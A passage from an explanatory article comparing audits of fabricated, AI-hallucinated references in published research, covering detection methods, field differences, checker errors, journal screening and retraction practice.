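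*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the true number could be higher still. The team checked 111 million references from a sample of PubMed Central papers and three preprint servers, which host papers before or without peer review. They searched for every title, including those of references without an identifier, in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and a second attempt at reading the titles left 1.54% unmatched. The team then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

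Such a search still misses some real works, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models were widely used, rather than counting every unmatched reference as a hallucination. That earlier level was stable through late 2022. It was also low enough for a small rise to be noticeable, unlike the steady 6% of defective citations in court filings.

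By August 2025, the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references. The Lancet audit's figure for the end of that year works out at about 0.013%, one-twentieth as much. If the excluded references accounted for the whole gap, a little over 1% of them would have to be fabricated. Some of the gap may instead exist because authors began citing more real works that the indexes lack, which would raise the excess, or because the Lancet team's filters discarded some fabricated references. The size of the gap is still a good reason to treat the audit's count of 4,046 as a minimum.

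Both methods could also miss a fabricated reference that authors copy from one another. Google Scholar may give the nonexistent work its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. They accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fabrication could pass once enough papers had copied it.

### What caused the rise

Topaz's team names three possible sources of fabricated references: careless use of AI, intentional misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. These can overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot. In an interview with a Chinese newspaper (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*), Topaz said that the study confirmed the problem but did not determine its cause.

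Some of the papers look like the work of a paper mill. The same two core coauthors appear on 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025, which contain 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. But 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these are probably honest mistakes by people who did not check an AI tool's output.

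Based on the low rate in 2023, paper mills and dishonest authors would account for at most a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026 if they had carried on as before. ChatGPT was already available in 2023, so that year is not a baseline from before AI. The audit has no earlier data, but Zhao and colleagues provide such a baseline with their stable results for 2020 to 2022. People sometimes invent references without AI, but rarely enough that the research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini knew of no reported case when they wrote *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*.

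Both studies found that the steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Topaz's team explains the delay by the 100 to 200 days that a paper usually takes to get from submission to publication, but that alone would put the first affected papers in print by mid-2023, a year before the steep rise. The remaining year may reflect the time it took researchers to adopt the tools. Zhao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research agents that collect references from the web. If they are right, retrieval-augmented assistants contributed to the increase, but neither study has data on which tools the authors used.

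Other evidence does link the rise to AI in general. On the preprint server arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts had higher rates of hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect), and the same was true of individual papers. But an author can cite a fabricated work without using AI. *HalluCitation Matters* points out that the entry may come from Google Scholar or a reference manager. When Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GhostCite*, 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

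Readers usually learn which tool was used only when an author names it. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, most of which could not be found in public databases. They apparently started with real papers, so the fabrication happened during formatting, not during a search for sources.

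Topaz became interested in the subject after a similar mistake. A chatbot that Topaz was using to polish a commentary added a fabricated reference. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but the journal's editor caught it.

### Why other audits give different rates

Nature's news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, examined just over 4,000 publications from 2025 for *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). The sample covered all subjects and included equal numbers from five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, all the flagged references were to real works, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

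If the same share of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 were affected, the total would be more than 110,000. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a range of about 90,000 to 145,000. The number could be higher because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software rated as having some risk of hallucinated citations. Smaller publishers may also have fewer resources for catching bad references.

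Most of the other audits cover computing conferences, which publish much of the research in that field. Xu and colleagues examined eight AI and computer security venues. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) studied 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

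| Audit | Papers | Share affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS | about 1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues | 1.6% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three conferences on language technology | 2.6% |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four computing conferences | 2% to 6% |

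Differences between fields explain part of the spread. Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to four collections and found excess rates ranging from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The rate on arXiv was 0.39%. These rates are per reference, which makes them look deceptively small next to the figures in the table. The share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points across the four collections.

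The audits also count different things. *HalluCitation Matters* found that the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose only to 1.61% in 2025. That earlier period includes almost three years before ChatGPT, so the study's "invalid" citations probably include many human errors. The 2% to 6% in the last row includes references with reworded titles.

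A reference can also count as hallucinated in one audit and valid in another. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper but got every author's name wrong. Zhao et al. and Xu et al. compared only titles, so both would have accepted it.

### When the detector creates the fabrications

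In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. İlter re-examined the data after a reader's question and withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the text that followed, so they led nowhere, just as invented DOIs would. The software had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

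İlter repeated the audit with the papers' original source files and checked doubtful references by hand, with help from Claude. This time 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, less than a hundredth of the original rate. The first version had flagged none of the 13, and nine were in papers it had failed to read.

Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real works. Two had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a program that only checks whether the identifier works would have passed them. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, which makes the rate for all survey papers of this kind less certain than would be expected from the number of references.

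Ready-made checkers have similar trouble. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the bad references. Most of the audits in the table therefore relied on people to confirm what software had flagged. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, this took 16 people about a month, and only 739 of the 2,530 flagged citations (29%) were invalid.

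### Screening, corrections and retractions

Published papers contain only the fabrications that got past editors and reviewers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI says its software flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work.

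Ordinary peer review seems to remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Deliberate screening can remove many more fabricated references. In final checks before its 2026 conference, ACL, the main association for research on language technology, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers and rejected those papers. An audit of the published proceedings would miss all of them. As more publishers screen submissions, the rate of fabricated references in published papers could fall even if authors submit as many as before.

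Publishers rarely act on fabricated references once a paper is in print. Topaz told 林 that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the audit. Only about 45 of the 2,810 had been, so a count based on correction and retraction notices would have missed almost all the papers the audit found.

Some papers in the audit lack a notice only because journals take time to issue one. PNAS took about nine months to retract the commentary with references generated by Copilot, and many of the audited papers had been out for less time than that. The share with a notice should therefore rise, though nobody knows by how much.

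Editors also disagree about when to retract. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. Resnik and Hosseini would treat hallucinated citations as misconduct when the citations serve as data, as in a literature review. A journal that follows Topaz's approach will retract fewer papers than one that follows Bauchner and Rivara's, even if both publish the same number of fabricated references.

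Retraction notices are more useful than scans of reference lists for learning how a fabrication happened. The PNAS notice, like the court's opinion in *Farris*, names the tool and records what the authors used it for, which a scan can't show.

### Library requests and official reports

Librarians find fabricated references when readers ask for works that do not exist, or when librarians check a paper's sources themselves. In March 2026, Retraction Watch wrote about a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist. Such discoveries can expose fabrications that publishers missed, but they don't provide a rate, because most people who get a false reference from a chatbot never ask a library for it, and those who do ask are more likely to need help with works they can't find.

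Government and consultancy reports have also cited invented sources. Zhao and colleagues mention a US government report on children's health that contained fake citations, which officials played down. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full...* (Hale, 2026) describes hallucinations in a report from one of the largest consulting firms.

Each of these cases came to light because someone chose to examine a prominent report. Nobody has published how many comparable reports people have checked and found sound, so the cases cannot be used to calculate a rate. A random sample would be hard to draw and check, since no index covers all such reports and many of their sources are web pages and internal documents that scholarly databases do not list.
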